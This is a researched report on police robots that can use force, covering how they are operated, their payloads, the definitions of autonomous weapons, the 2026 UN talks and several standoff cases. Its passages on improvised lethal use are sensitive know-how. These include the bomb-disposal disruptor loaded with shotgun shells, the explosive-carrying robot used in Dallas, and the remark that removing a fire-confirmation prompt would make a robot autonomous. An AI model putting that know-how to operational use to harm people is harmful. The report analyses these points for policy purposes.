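# Police and counter-terrorism robots that can use force, and where human control must remain

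## What these robots are and how they are operated

Police robots are ground vehicles, walking machines and small aircraft that officers send into places too dangerous to enter themselves. A person steers nearly all of the armed ones from a distance, which engineers call teleoperation. Bomb squads were the first police units to adopt robots. SWAT teams, the American units that train for armed standoffs and high-risk raids, and counter-terrorism units, whose suspects may carry explosives, adopted them later. Officers use the robots to search buildings, talk with people who have shut themselves in, and look for the wounded. Police have also used robots a few times to hurt or kill a suspect, most notably in Dallas in 2016, when officers attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot and killed a gunman with it.

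Robots are attractive in all of these jobs because they provide standoff capability, which means being able to observe someone, act on him or use force against him from far enough away that officers stay out of danger. An officer who is not in the room cannot be shot there and, at least in principle, has less reason to shoot first. But software now does part of the driving, searching and spotting that people used to do, and some of the machines can carry weapons. Which decisions must stay with a person, and what that person needs in order to make them properly, depend a good deal on what the machines are and who does what during an operation.

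*Regulating Police Robots*, a legal survey by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, adopts a broad definition of a robot as a mechanical object that takes in its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts on the world. This definition includes both drones flown by hand and self-driving cars, so the word "robot" alone indicates little about how much control a person has.

The British Army built the first bomb-disposal robot in 1972 to deal with suspected car bombs in Northern Ireland, according to Undark (2023). The New York Police Department says it has used robots in hostage and hazardous-material incidents since the 1970s, Route Fifty reported in *Police Departments Experiment With 70-Pound Robot Dog* (2021). American bomb squads generally began using robots in the 1980s but did not buy them widely until the early 2000s, according to the roboticist Robin Murphy, whom Samantha Kelly of Bloomberg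 interviewed for *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (2025).

### The main types

The standard machine is still the heavy bomb-disposal robot, which runs on wheels or tracks and has a long jointed arm with a gripper. The F6-A, from Northrop Grumman's subsidiary Remotec, weighs 485 pounds (220 kg), has four cameras, and can lift 25 pounds (11 kg) with its arm fully extended. It is 29 inches wide and only just fits through many interior doors. These robots stay in service for a long time. The U.S. Secret Service, for example, paid to have its F6 robots rebuilt as a newer Remotec model, the Spartan, instead of replacing them. Lighter machines do some of the same work. The PackBot, which iRobot first developed for the military, is small enough to carry, and officers have used its audio system to speak with hostage-takers. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency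 that arrests and deports immigrants, spent about $78,000 on a robot from the Canadian firm Icor Technology that can also release smoke.

Throwable scout robots are much smaller. The best-known, ReconRobotics' Throwbot, is a two-wheeled cylinder that weighs little more than a pound. An officer tosses it through a window or around a corner, then drives it by remote control and uses its camera to show the team what is in the next room. It cannot open doors, climb stairs or carry a useful load.

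Four-legged robots attract most of the publicity, and the one police buy most often is Spot, made by the Massachusetts company Boston Dynamics. It weighs 75 pounds (34 kg), about as much as a German shepherd, and runs for around an hour and a half on a battery. Kelly puts its starting price at about $100,000. Its legs let it climb stairs and step over debris that would stop many wheeled machines, and an optional arm lets it open doors. Murphy questions whether the extra mobility justifies the cost and complexity for an ordinary department, and that doubt seems fair.

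Indoor drones are small aircraft that can hover in a hallway and look into an upstairs room. John Ragosa, a Massachusetts state trooper who operates both kinds of machine, told Kelly that drones last only 20 to 30 minutes. Indoor drones are different from the outdoor drones that some departments launch from rooftops to answer emergency calls. Isaacs and colleagues note that police in Chula Vista, California, began doing this in 2018 and that their drones had answered more than 16,000 calls by 2023.

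### One deployment, step by step

In 2024 a man in Hyannis, Massachusetts, held his mother at knifepoint and fired at officers. The state police sent in the robot Spot to corner him, then used tear gas and arrested him. Ragosa, of the state police bomb squad, operated the robot.

The operator first sets up out of the line of fire, behind a vehicle or in a neighbouring building. Spot's operator uses a tablet with hand grips and thumb controls, much like a video-game controller. Heavier robots usually come with a larger console, something like a laptop in a hard case. The operator drives with one set of controls and moves the cameras and arm with others, so on an older machine one person may be doing several jobs at once.

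The robot depends on its control link, which carries commands out and brings pictures and sound back. For example, a specification on BidNet Direct, a site that collects public tenders, requires a four-legged robot with a handheld wireless controller, an encrypted link that works over at least 150 metres in a city, a speed of at least 3 miles an hour, and two-way audio. Concrete and steel shorten the range of any radio. Some heavy robots can trail a cable instead, which avoids this problem, but the cable can snag on furniture and stairs. If the link fails, the operator loses both the picture and the controls, and the robot does whatever its maker programmed for that case, usually stopping where it is.

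The operator relies on the robot's cameras to know what is in the room. Spot sends live video to the operator's tablet, and other officers can watch it on larger screens nearby. A thermal camera can pick out a warm body in a dark room. The view is narrower than that of a person standing in the doorway, and the video arrives slightly late, so threats are harder to judge.

To open a closed door, the operator steers the arm's gripper to the handle, turns it, and pushes or drives the robot through. The arm can also put down a telephone, pull away a blanket or pick up a weapon. Isaacs and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which Los Angeles County sheriff's deputies used a robot to take a gun from a barricaded man.

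The person operating the robot is generally not in charge. In American practice, an incident commander runs the scene, a tactical leader directs the entry team, and negotiators decide what to say over the robot's speaker. The operator, often a technician on loan from the bomb squad, as Ragosa was, moves the robot where they want it and describes what is on the screen. In Hyannis, the robot was used to approach the man and hold his attention, and officers supplied the tear gas. Had the gas been on the robot, one person would have ordered its release and another would have pressed the button, both relying on the same video feed.

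### What the software already does

Isaacs and colleagues describe a spectrum of ways to divide the work between person and machine. At one end is plain teleoperation, where the operator commands every movement, as with most bomb-disposal robots. In assisted teleoperation, the software sometimes intervenes, for instance by stopping the robot from hitting a wall that the operator is steering towards. Some machines add what Isaacs and colleagues call action support, where the operator picks an object and the software works out the grip. Under shared or supervisory control, the operator sets a destination, watches the robot travel there, and overrides it if necessary. At the far end, which they call executive control, a person sets a general goal, such as patrolling a car park, and the robot may pursue it with nobody watching.

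One robot can operate at several of these points on the same day, as Spot does. Its balance is fully automatic because no operator could place four feet by hand. The operator uses a tablet to set a direction and a speed, and software decides every step. Stair climbing works the same way. Obstacle avoidance runs in the background while a person drives.

Mapping is also automatic, and it may be the most useful function on the list for police. A lidar sensor, which measures distance by timing pulses of laser light, builds a three-dimensional plan of a building as the robot walks through it. A police user of another robot told Police Magazine that such a map shows a SWAT team the barriers ahead better than ordinary video does. He recalled a team that had to enter without knowing what was inside after officers heard shots, and found that the suspect had already killed himself.

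Spot can also walk a route by itself. Someone first takes it along the route, the software stores the path, and the robot then repeats it on command or on a schedule. Factories use this for inspections. The version that ICE has bought can also repeat missions with very little input from an operator, according to UA.News' *More than 300 Boston Dynamics employees oppose ICE deal*, which relays a report by Ars Technica.

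Some police and security robots have software, separate from the software that moves their legs, that interprets what their cameras pick up. Some read licence plates, match faces, or raise an alert when a person enters a restricted area. These functions are more closely tied to decisions about using force because they pick out a person. Not all robots have them. Boston Dynamics said the four robot dogs guarding World Cup sites in 2026 had no facial recognition, according to FedScoop's *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts*. Kelly found that Spot still relies on its human operator for decisions in standoffs.

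### Payloads and what they do to a person

A payload is anything a robot carries for a task. Most payloads are harmless, such as cameras, gas detectors, a loudspeaker or a robotic arm. Payloads that act on people vary widely in their effects.

Chemical agents are meant to do the least harm. Pepper spray inflames the eyes and airways, forcing the eyes shut and making breathing painful. Tear gas causes burning, tears and coughing. Both are riskier in a closed room, where the dose builds up and the person may have no way out. Isaacs and colleagues report that police outside the United States have put both on robots, along with paintballs and an electrically charged riot-control device. An electric-shock weapon such as a Taser fires two darts and passes a current between them that locks the muscles. The person usually falls, which can do more damage than the current.

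Drones can also carry devices that use noise to startle and disorient people. One of these, Typhon, from the company Sky-Hero, fires five blasts of 165 decibels each. Isaacs and colleagues compare that with roughly 140 decibels for a handgun shot. Because the decibel scale is logarithmic, Typhon's sound pressure would be about 18 times as high. Isaacs and colleagues give no measuring distance for either figure, and loudness falls off quickly with distance, so the comparison is rough. But 140 decibels is the limit for sudden noise in American workplace safety rules, and a blast well above it in a small room could permanently damage hearing.

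The disruptor is a short, thick barrel that a bomb technician clamps to the robot's arm to disable bombs. A blank cartridge, often of shotgun size, drives a slug of water out of the barrel fast enough to rip apart the battery, wires and detonator before the circuit can set off the bomb. The technician aims through the robot's camera and fires from the console. Many disruptors also take solid projectiles, and some take ordinary shotgun shells. The water alone can severely wound or kill someone across a room, and with a live shell the device is in effect a remote-controlled shotgun. A bomb squad that owns a disruptor can therefore already use lethal force by robot, even if its department has never considered this.

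Robots can also carry explosive charges and guns. Bomb squads routinely use small charges to destroy suspicious packages, which is why the Dallas police had explosives available. Ghost Robotics, an American maker of four-legged robots, has demonstrated one carrying a firearm. Boston Dynamics forbids customers to arm Spot, and in 2022 it led six robotics companies in a public pledge against weaponising their products.

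### How common they are

Boston Dynamics told Kelly that, as of November 2025, more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada used Spot. This is the most widely quoted figure, but the company sells the robot and has every reason to make it look established. Even if the figure is accurate, it does not justify the word "standard" in Bloomberg's headline, because the United States alone has several hundred accredited bomb squads and about 18,000 law-enforcement agencies. Fleets are also small. Houston has three Spots, the Massachusetts State Police two and Las Vegas one. New York suspended its trial of the robot in 2021 after a public backlash, then brought it back and bought two. Around 2,000 Spots were at work worldwide, mostly for industrial customers. There is no comparable count of older bomb-disposal robots, but police certainly have far more of them.

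Police pay more than the list price. The most basic Spot cost $74,000 in 2021, according to Route Fifty, and Kelly's $100,000 figure is also a starting price. The Massachusetts machines cost about $250,000 each with accessories, and state grants covered most of that.

Federal agencies are now also buying robots for work beyond bomb disposal. ATF (2024), which enforces firearms and explosives law, requested four-legged robots for the teams that serve its high-risk warrants. GovContractFinder's *ATF Man-Portable Robot Program Quadruped (Legged) Robots* (2025) lists the resulting award at about $1.85 million. The Drug Enforcement Administration has sought robots for barricades and hazardous warrants, according to Sweetspot's *Advanced Robotic Vehicles*.

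ICE's purchase has drawn the most attention. On August 27, 2026 the agency published a forecast, an early notice of a planned purchase, for $1 million to $2 million worth of Spots for "inspection, situational awareness, and hazard assessment" in dangerous places. The Next Web's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition* (2026) estimated from Spot's list price that the money might buy robots numbering in the low tens. ICE bought four, at about $326,000 each including accessories. Wriston and Chapin (2026), in *ICE buys $1.3 million in robot dogs from Connecticut company*, found in the contract record that ICE signed the $1,304,296 order on September 25 with RADeCO, a Connecticut distributor, without seeking competing bids. RADeCO's version, the Cerberus, adds thermal cameras, longer-range radios and detectors for chemical and radiological hazards.

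ICE's plans for the four robots are not entirely clear. Scripps News' *New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* reported that ICE's records mention smuggling tunnels at the southwest border. The records also mention a five-foot arm for looking into crawl spaces and on top of closets and bunk beds, which suggests the robots may be used where people live. Boston Dynamics told Scripps News that any suggestion the robots would support detentions or deportations was false, but when FedScoop asked about the plan, an ICE spokesperson referred to the tools officers need to arrest and remove people. More than 300 of Boston Dynamics' roughly 1,400 employees signed a petition against the deal.

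The company's terms of sale prohibit using Spot to harm or intimidate anyone. It can respond to a breach by cancelling the licence, stopping software updates or suing, but only after the fact, and it has no override during an operation. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, told FedScoop that the practical checks during an operation are the agent with the controller, the way the government has set up the network, and the prospect of being held to account later.

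## What makes a weapon autonomous, and why most armed police robots are not

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Almost no armed police robot meets this definition, because a human operator controls it, which is also a practical check on the robot. A robot carrying a loaded disruptor can balance, climb stairs and map a house by itself without being an autonomous weapon, as long as a person picks the target and gives the command to fire. Even a gun bolted to a wall is an autonomous weapon if it shoots whoever its sensor picks out.

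### Three definitions compared

The Congressional Research Service (2020), which advises the US Congress, noted that diplomats had no single accepted definition of an autonomous weapon. They still have no binding definition, but three wordings now dominate the discussion.

The most common definition comes from the US Department of Defense, according to *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University. The department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, covers weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". "Engage" is the military word for attack. The word "further" is there because somebody always switches the weapon on, and what matters is whether anybody has to do anything after that. The 2023 revision drops the word "human", but Aurel Sari (2026), an international lawyer, points out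 in a working paper on target selection that the directive defines an operator as a person. The department also counts a weapon as autonomous when an operator can watch and override it, as long as it needs no further input to attack. So a police department that bought a self-firing device with a stop button would still own an autonomous weapon under this definition.

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, described autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". In the ICRC's account, a person activates the weapon, its sensors compare what they detect with a target profile, and a match triggers the strike. A target profile is a general description, such as the heat and shape of a human body. The user therefore doesn't know exactly whom or what the weapon will hit,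 or when and where. A weapon can work this way without artificial intelligence. A landmine that explodes under a footstep does, with weight as its only criterion.

The newest wording comes from a report that the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons adopted by consensus in September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes paragraph 25, which covers a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

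All three definitions depend on whether a person or the machine selects and attacks the target. None of them mentions movement, and the American directive excludes unarmed platforms, however well they steer themselves.

The definitions differ on harm that falls short of death, which matters more to police than to armies. "Apply force" in the ICRC's wording covers an electric shock or a jet of pepper gel as well as a bullet, and "engage" in the American one is not limited to killing. The UN paragraph is narrower because the system must be able to kill. Delegates argued over this until the last week. In a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), South Korea suggests the words "with lethal force" and Panama objects that the law of war protects civilians from injury as well as death. Under the compromise, a system able to kill meets the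 definition even when its user only means to injure someone or destroy an object. A drone that found people and sprayed them with pepper gel by itself would be autonomous under the ICRC's wording but probably not under the UN's, though this is uncertain because less-lethal weapons sometimes kill.

According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, read an understanding into the record before the group adopted its report. He said that a system's capabilities are what count, whatever its designers intended. Ireland had opposed adding the words "designed to", arguing that they would open a loophole. On the chair's reading, a drone with a self-firing mode seems to count as autonomous even if the police department that owns it never turns the mode on. American officials have tended to look instead at how a weapon is used. In their scheme, a missile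 that can recognise tanks is semi-autonomous when the operator picks out one tank and fires at it, but autonomous when the operator sends it to circle over an area and find a tank for itself.

### Who does what in a use of force

"Selects and attacks" covers several tasks, and software can take over some of them without the rest. Suppose a man with a rifle is somewhere in a two-storey house. A machine sent against him has to move to the house, search the rooms, detect that a shape under a blanket is a person, and classify the object in his hand as a gun or something else. Then a person or the machine has to choose him as the target, aim the weapon, fire it, and stop if he puts the rifle down.

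The definitions depend on choosing a target and firing at it. Classifying people can amount to choosing targets when no person decides whether to act on the classification. A device that fires on anyone its software labels as armed chooses its targets by labeling them.

The table divides these jobs between person and software in five test cases.

| Function | Driven bomb robot carrying explosive | Self-navigating unarmed robot | Camera that flags guns | Drone that locks on to a person the pilot picked | Sentry gun that fires by itself |
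|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | Person | Software | Fixed in place | Person, then software after the lock | Fixed in place |
| Search | Person | Software | Software | Person | Software |
| Detect a person | Person | Software, or a person watching | Software | Person | Software |
| Classify as armed | Person | Person watching | Software, then a person checks | Person | Software, or nobody |
| Choose the target | Person | No target | Person | Person | Software |
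| Aim | Person | No weapon | Person | Software | Software |
| Fire | Person | No weapon | Person | Person commits the drone, software completes the attack | Software |
| Stop | Person, until the blast | Person | Person | Person, if the link holds | Person, if anyone is watching |
| Autonomous weapon? | No | No | No | Disputed | Yes |

The driven bomb robot, the kind the Dallas police used, is the easiest to classify as not autonomous. The explosive had no sensor and could not pick anyone out. Whether the driver can see enough to decide well is a serious question about the quality of human control, but the definition depends only on whether a person made the choice.

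The word "autonomous" misleads people because a robot can navigate by itself without being an autonomous weapon. An unarmed Spot that repeats a patrol route with nobody steering is autonomous in the engineer's sense. If its owner mounted a gun on it and left the trigger with an officer, it would be a weapon, but still not an autonomous one. If an armed robot already detects people, turning it into an autonomous weapon might take only a few lines of code that remove a request for confirmation before firing.

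The gun-flagging camera is harder to classify than it appears in the table. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, concluded that the expert group's draft definition would not cover software that only advises people about targets. The United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) similarly separates software that informs an operator's choice from software that selects targets the operator didn't know about when activating the weapon. That puts the camera outside the definition, since an officer still has to go and look, then decide what to do.

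But the final UN wording is looser than the draft that SIPRI examined. Earlier versions required a weapon and its components to be "functionally integrated", which Sari takes to mean that a component counted only if the weapon could not work without it. The adopted text requires only that they operate together. Sari worries that sensors in a large network could now count as parts of an autonomous weapon because they might supply it with data, and that nobody could say in advance which ones. The chair insisted that the new phrase means the same as the old. For a police camera, the practical line is still fairly clear. The camera is not part of an autonomous weapon while an officer decides whether to shoot after an alert, but it would become part of one if a city wired the alert directly to an armed turret.

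The camera can still contribute to harm even though it falls outside the definition. In October 2025 police in Baltimore County, Maryland, handcuffed a sixteen-year-old at gunpoint after a school's detection software flagged his bag of crisps as a gun. People made every decision about force that evening, based on a false label.

A sentry gun that watches a strip of ground, detects a person, aims and fires by itself is clearly an autonomous weapon. The usual example is South Korea's SGR-A1, built for the border with the North, although its maker said in 2010 that a person had to decide to fire. If that is right, the gun was remote-controlled in service, and it could count as autonomous only if it also had an automatic mode. Even then, the answer could differ between the chair's test, which is based on capability, and the American approach, which is concerned with use.

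In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages against a couple who had set up a crude sentry gun, a shotgun rigged to fire when anyone opened a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse. The blast badly injured a trespasser's leg. The court reasoned that owners may not do with a device what they could not lawfully have done in person. A police sentry gun would raise the same problem. It might well detect that a person has crossed a line, but it would also have to determine whether that person was about to kill somebody, which is what would justify an officer in shooting.

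A robot that uses force to protect itself is a less obvious case. When the UN group was about to adopt its report, Türkiye put on record its understanding that the rules on human control leave room for autonomous functions within limits a person has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". Navigation is fairly harmless, but self-protection may not be. If a police robot gave a shock to anyone who grabbed it, touch alone would determine who got hurt, and the purpose would be to protect equipment. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban that would cover lethal devices of this kind, prohibiting autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons".

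### The drone that locks on

Consumer drones can already keep a camera on a cyclist or skier without the pilot's help. The pilot draws a box around the person on the screen, and the software finds that person in each new frame and steers the drone to keep them in view. An attack drone does the same and then flies into the target. This helps armies because jamming often cuts the control link in the last stretch of a flight, and a drone that has locked onto its target can continue without the link. Indoors, concrete could also cut the link.

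There is a good case that such a drone is not an autonomous weapon. A person decided that this particular man was the target and committed the weapon to attacking him. The drone then only guides itself to him, as homing missiles have done for decades, and the American directive classes weapons of that sort as semi-autonomous. Paragraph 25 of the UN text also supports this view. It keeps a system within the definition when people have given it only a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but makes an exception when people have themselves determined a specific target or group of targets. The chair's example of such a group was a particular formation that personnel had identified. By that test, a drone told to attack "anyone in the building with a gun" would not qualify for the exception, because the drone would choose the person. Good tracking may also be safer than having a nervous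 pilot steer over a bad video link.

Ireland objected that the exception creates a loophole because the operator's assessment "degrades over time" as the weapon travels. Brazil wanted to tie the exception to the moment and circumstances of the attack, and Panama, Nigeria and New Zealand supported this. Germany, which preferred a broad definition, thought Brazil's wording might address the worry that leaving out fire-and-forget weapons would narrow the definition too much. Bangladesh thought the word order mattered, because a "specific group of targets" could let a system find individuals within a broad category, whereas a "group of specific targets" would mean that a person had determined each one. The ICRC and several states favoured the second version, but the chair was still explaining the first when he read out his understanding on the final day.

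The objection about time is much stronger in police work. An army may attack an enemy fighter because he is a fighter, and he will usually still be one when the drone arrives. Police may use lethal force only against an imminent threat, which can end in a second. A drone flying at 15 metres a second takes ten seconds to cover 150 metres. In that time a man can drop his gun or put his hands up, or a child can run to him, and nobody can call the drone off if the link has gone.

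Tracking software can also switch to the wrong person. For example, the target may step behind a pillar and someone of the same build may step out. If the drone locks on to the second person and continues its attack, it has selected a target itself, by mistake, because the pilot chose only the first person.

On balance, a lock-on drone falls outside the definition when the pilot has picked one individual, the software cannot switch to another, and the flight is short. If the drone can search for a lost target and resume the attack, there is a strong case for calling it an autonomous weapon. The exception for groups seems to have no place in policing, because police have to justify force against each person by what that person is doing. New Zealand asked that the exception not exempt such weapons from other safeguards, which is the sensible reading. Even if a lock-on drone is not an autonomous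 weapon, a police force may have no lawful way to use it.

### What the UN talks agreed in November 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The expert group held thirty days of formal meetings from 2024 to 2026 to work on what its mandate called "a set of elements of an instrument".

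Its September report was a compromise that few liked. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* described the text as non-binding and reported that the United States had sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement over the weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others pushed through late changes that removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability and reliability. The report kept the requirement for human control. Russia told a preparatory meeting afterwards that each state should decide what form this control takes, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

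The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. After talks that ran past four in the morning, the conference instead agreed that the experts should "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relays the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported that some delegations had refused to accept the verb "negotiate". The group will then recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

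States have therefore agreed to write a text by 2028, but not that it will be binding. Most supported a treaty. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that backed one during the conference, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding commitments. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, said correctly that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", but under a consensus rule the same opponents will also have a veto in 2028.

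### Whether any of this reaches the police

Almost none of this applies directly to police. According to Anews, the new mandate is for an instrument on applying and implementing international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. A police siege in Massachusetts or Marseille is not an armed conflict. The convention has the same limit. When its members extended it to civil wars in 2001, they stated in Article 1 that it does not apply to riots, isolated and sporadic acts of violence, and similar disturbances.

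The expert group's text came closer to covering police use while it was still a draft. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December working draft, described human judgement and control as necessary to ensure compliance with "international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law). International law also includes human rights law, which governs police, so this wording left some room to cover them. By September 2026 the chair was describing the requirement as one of compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", a narrowing that Human Rights Watch lists among the last-minute changes. Even the earlier wording would have been a weak basis for regulating police, because the draft's first line, in brackets, limited the whole text to the scope of the convention.

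The General Assembly has no such limit. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons, in December 2023, affirmed that both humanitarian law and human rights law apply to these weapons. The ICRC's *Preserving human control over the use of force* (2025) records that its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, raised "the risks of using autonomous weapons for law enforcement operations" at the Assembly's consultations in May 2025. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, calling for negotiations on an instrument. In principle, these texts can cover police use. But Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and a general statement that human rights law applies gives police chiefs no guidance on what to buy.

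A future ban on autonomous weapons for soldiers would not necessarily apply to police. Treaties forbid soldiers to use tear gas as a method of warfare or to fire expanding bullets, but police in many countries lawfully use both. Governments could create the same difference in rules on autonomous weapons, either deliberately or by not mentioning police.

An international ban could still affect police by cutting off the supply of such weapons. The ICRC's proposed ban would cover development as well as use, and if no company could develop a gun that finds and attacks people by itself, no police department could buy one second-hand from the army. The ICRC's working paper gives the spread of these weapons into law enforcement as one reason for the ban. But the September text no longer mentions design or development, and after the November conference the ICRC was still asking states to prohibit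 weapons that target people.

For now, only human rights law and any national rules restrict police use of self-firing weapons. The ICRC thinks that police use of autonomous weapons against people would "likely be incompatible" with human rights law, which requires force to be absolutely necessary and a last resort. That view is persuasive where a machine fires on anyone who matches a profile, but it is harder to apply to a drone that follows a man an officer picked a few seconds earlier.

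## Robots in hostage rescue and standoffs with armed suspects

Police usually send robots into standoffs to look, carry things or talk. A standoff begins when a suspect, usually believed to be armed, barricades himself inside a building, sometimes with hostages, and refuses to surrender. Officers surround the building, negotiators try to reach him, and the commander decides whether to wait or send a team in. Entry is the most dangerous part. An officer who meets an armed man across a bedroom may have a second to judge what he is about to do, while an officer watching a robot's camera feed from behind a wall has much longer.

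### What the robot does before officers go in

If a drone shows that the suspect is in the back bedroom, officers can take cover from that room, bring other people out at the front, and avoid accidentally opening a door onto him. Someone may still have to take a risk to deliver the robot. Police Magazine describes a domestic call in North Carolina where a barricaded man had fired on deputies. A state agent helped with a Throwbot camera robot, but two officers still went up with shields.

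If a suspect does not answer his phone, a robot can carry one to him or relay a negotiator's voice through its speaker, so nobody has to stand at the door. Lundberg and Christensen (2007) interviewed officers from a SWAT unit in Stockholm for *Assessment of Man-portable Robots for Law Enforcement Agencies*. The officers said that suspects often ask for food or cigarettes. A robot can deliver these, and each trip gives the police another look at the suspect's mood, his weapon and any hostages. One of the unit's negotiations had lasted 44 hours, and its teams needed relief after six to nine hours.

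An officer who opens a door is exposed, because the suspect can aim at the doorway. A robot with an arm can open the door while the team stays back. Los Angeles police also have a remote-controlled vehicle, weighing 39,000 pounds (about 18 tonnes), that tears into buildings. According to Police Magazine, one of its purposes is to reduce the need for SWAT teams to rush in.

Sending a robot to check a room before officers enter can protect the suspect as well as the officers. If the robot's camera shows that he is holding a phone, officers are less likely to mistake it for a gun when they go in. When he agrees to surrender, he can leave his gun on the floor for the robot to collect, so officers don't have to approach him while it is within his reach. If he shoots at the robot, an officer behind cover usually has no need to shoot back.

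These are good reasons to expect fewer shootings if the commander uses the extra time. But a commander who can see inside might order an entry he would otherwise have put off. Waiting can also do harm, for instance to a wounded hostage or a man who has taken an overdose. Lundberg and Christensen thought that a robot might frighten a suspect or make him more aggressive, but they could not test this in their trial.

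### The Sacramento knife

On June 18, 2026, deputies surrounded a house in south Sacramento, California, where a 30-year-old man wanted for breaking his parole was hiding. Deputies said he had reportedly been seen earlier with a firearm and was not responding to negotiators, according to CBS News' *Sacramento County deputies use drone to disarm suspect in standoff*.

The sheriff's office sent in a DJI Avata 2, a hobby drone with guards around its propellers that let it bump into walls without crashing. It weighs about 377 grams and starts at $999, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026). The pilot, who was flying the drone manually and wearing video goggles, found the man in a corner of the garage. He lay still, with a knife in one hand and the other hidden under his body. Deputies thought he was either playing dead or lying in wait.

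During a standoff in California, sheriff's deputies taped a strong magnet to the bottom of a drone, and the pilot flew it to within inches of a suspect armed with a knife, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026). The magnet caught the knife, and the drone had to pull several times before the knife came free, according to the description of the footage in Slashdot's *California Sheriff Says Their Drone Disarmed a Suspect, Shares Video on Instagram*. A robot dog then cleared debris, and deputies sent in a police dog, which bit the suspect. He was the only person reported hurt.

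The sheriff's office called this a nationwide first. It may be the first time a drone has done it, but Los Angeles County deputies used a ground robot to take a gun from a barricaded man in 2016. In *Robot Police Officers* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier called the drone's use a small step towards robot police officers. That overstates the machine's part, because a deputy chose the target and steered the drone throughout.

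Some viewers doubted the video, which the sheriff's office had set to the *Mission: Impossible* theme. One reader of Schneier's blog thought the man was either unconscious or acting. An Ars Technica headline, *Police tout using drone to disarm incapacitated person in “nationwide first”* (2026), also described him as incapacitated. The police account now largely matches that description. NBC Palm Springs reported that the drone team concluded he had an altered level of consciousness and was not setting an ambush. *PRESEDAN*, in the Serbian paper Novosti, relayed a Fox News report that he went to hospital before jail and that officials believed he had taken a large amount of drugs.

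Nothing in the coverage suggests that anyone staged the scene, but there is little independent confirmation. CBS News, NBC Palm Springs and DroneXL all appear to rely on the sheriff's office, and none quotes a doctor, a neighbour or the man himself. The video described him as armed with a knife and a firearm. CBS News reported only that a gun had been seen earlier, and neither CBS News nor NBC Palm Springs mentions deputies finding one. Body-camera footage or court records could settle most of these questions.

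The case is weak evidence that a drone can disarm somebody who resists. A man who was awake could have grabbed the drone or slashed at it, and pulling at a gun might fire it. But the drone did reduce the deputies' uncertainty. Officers standing over a man with a knife might well have shot him if he had suddenly moved. Once the knife was gone and he had not reacted, they had less reason to fear him, although they still could not see his other hand, which might have held a gun.

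The delay made the arrest safer for deputies, but if he had overdosed, it also kept him from treatment. DroneXL asked whether one pilot had improvised the tactic or a written policy covered it, and noted that the sheriff's office had not addressed the question. A policy would need to cover medical risk as well as payloads.

### What trials and surveys have found

In August 2025 Nottinghamshire Police in England announced a three-month trial of a robot dog for armed sieges, hostage negotiations and building searches. According to Biometric Update's *UK police force to test robot dog equipped with AI analytics*, it has small wheels on its four legs, a loudspeaker, a lidar for mapping rooms and a range of one kilometre. Its camera software is meant to spot handguns, knives, bats and hammers, but such software makes mistakes. The force's firearms trainers were to run the trial, judge whether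 the robot was worth £24,000, and report to the Home Office, the interior ministry. Police hoped to deploy it from 2026.

The announcement described a plan, so it is no evidence of how the robot performed. The trial also used training scenarios, which limits what it could show. Trainers can learn whether a robot gets through a door and whether its loudspeaker is clear, but not whether it calms a frightened man, because the person playing him knows that nobody will shoot him.

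Police in Łódź, Poland, have a remote-controlled robot dog for similar work. It can enter first, send back pictures and relay spoken commands. According to the Greek site Enikos, the police told the Polish broadcaster TVP World that it doesn't replace officers' judgement. CJTTEC, a technology testing centre linked to the US Justice Department, lists hostage and barricade incidents among the main uses of robot dogs but found that few agencies have them, largely because of cost. Honolulu police reportedly left a $150,000 robot dog unused for three years, according to Biometric Update.

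The most detailed field trial took place in Stockholm, where Lundberg and Christensen lent a PackBot with a camera to one of the city's eight SWAT teams from December 2006 to May 2007. The team trained for a day and appointed two operators, who practised about once a week. It took the robot only on missions with at least five officers, since smaller groups could not spare anyone to drive it.

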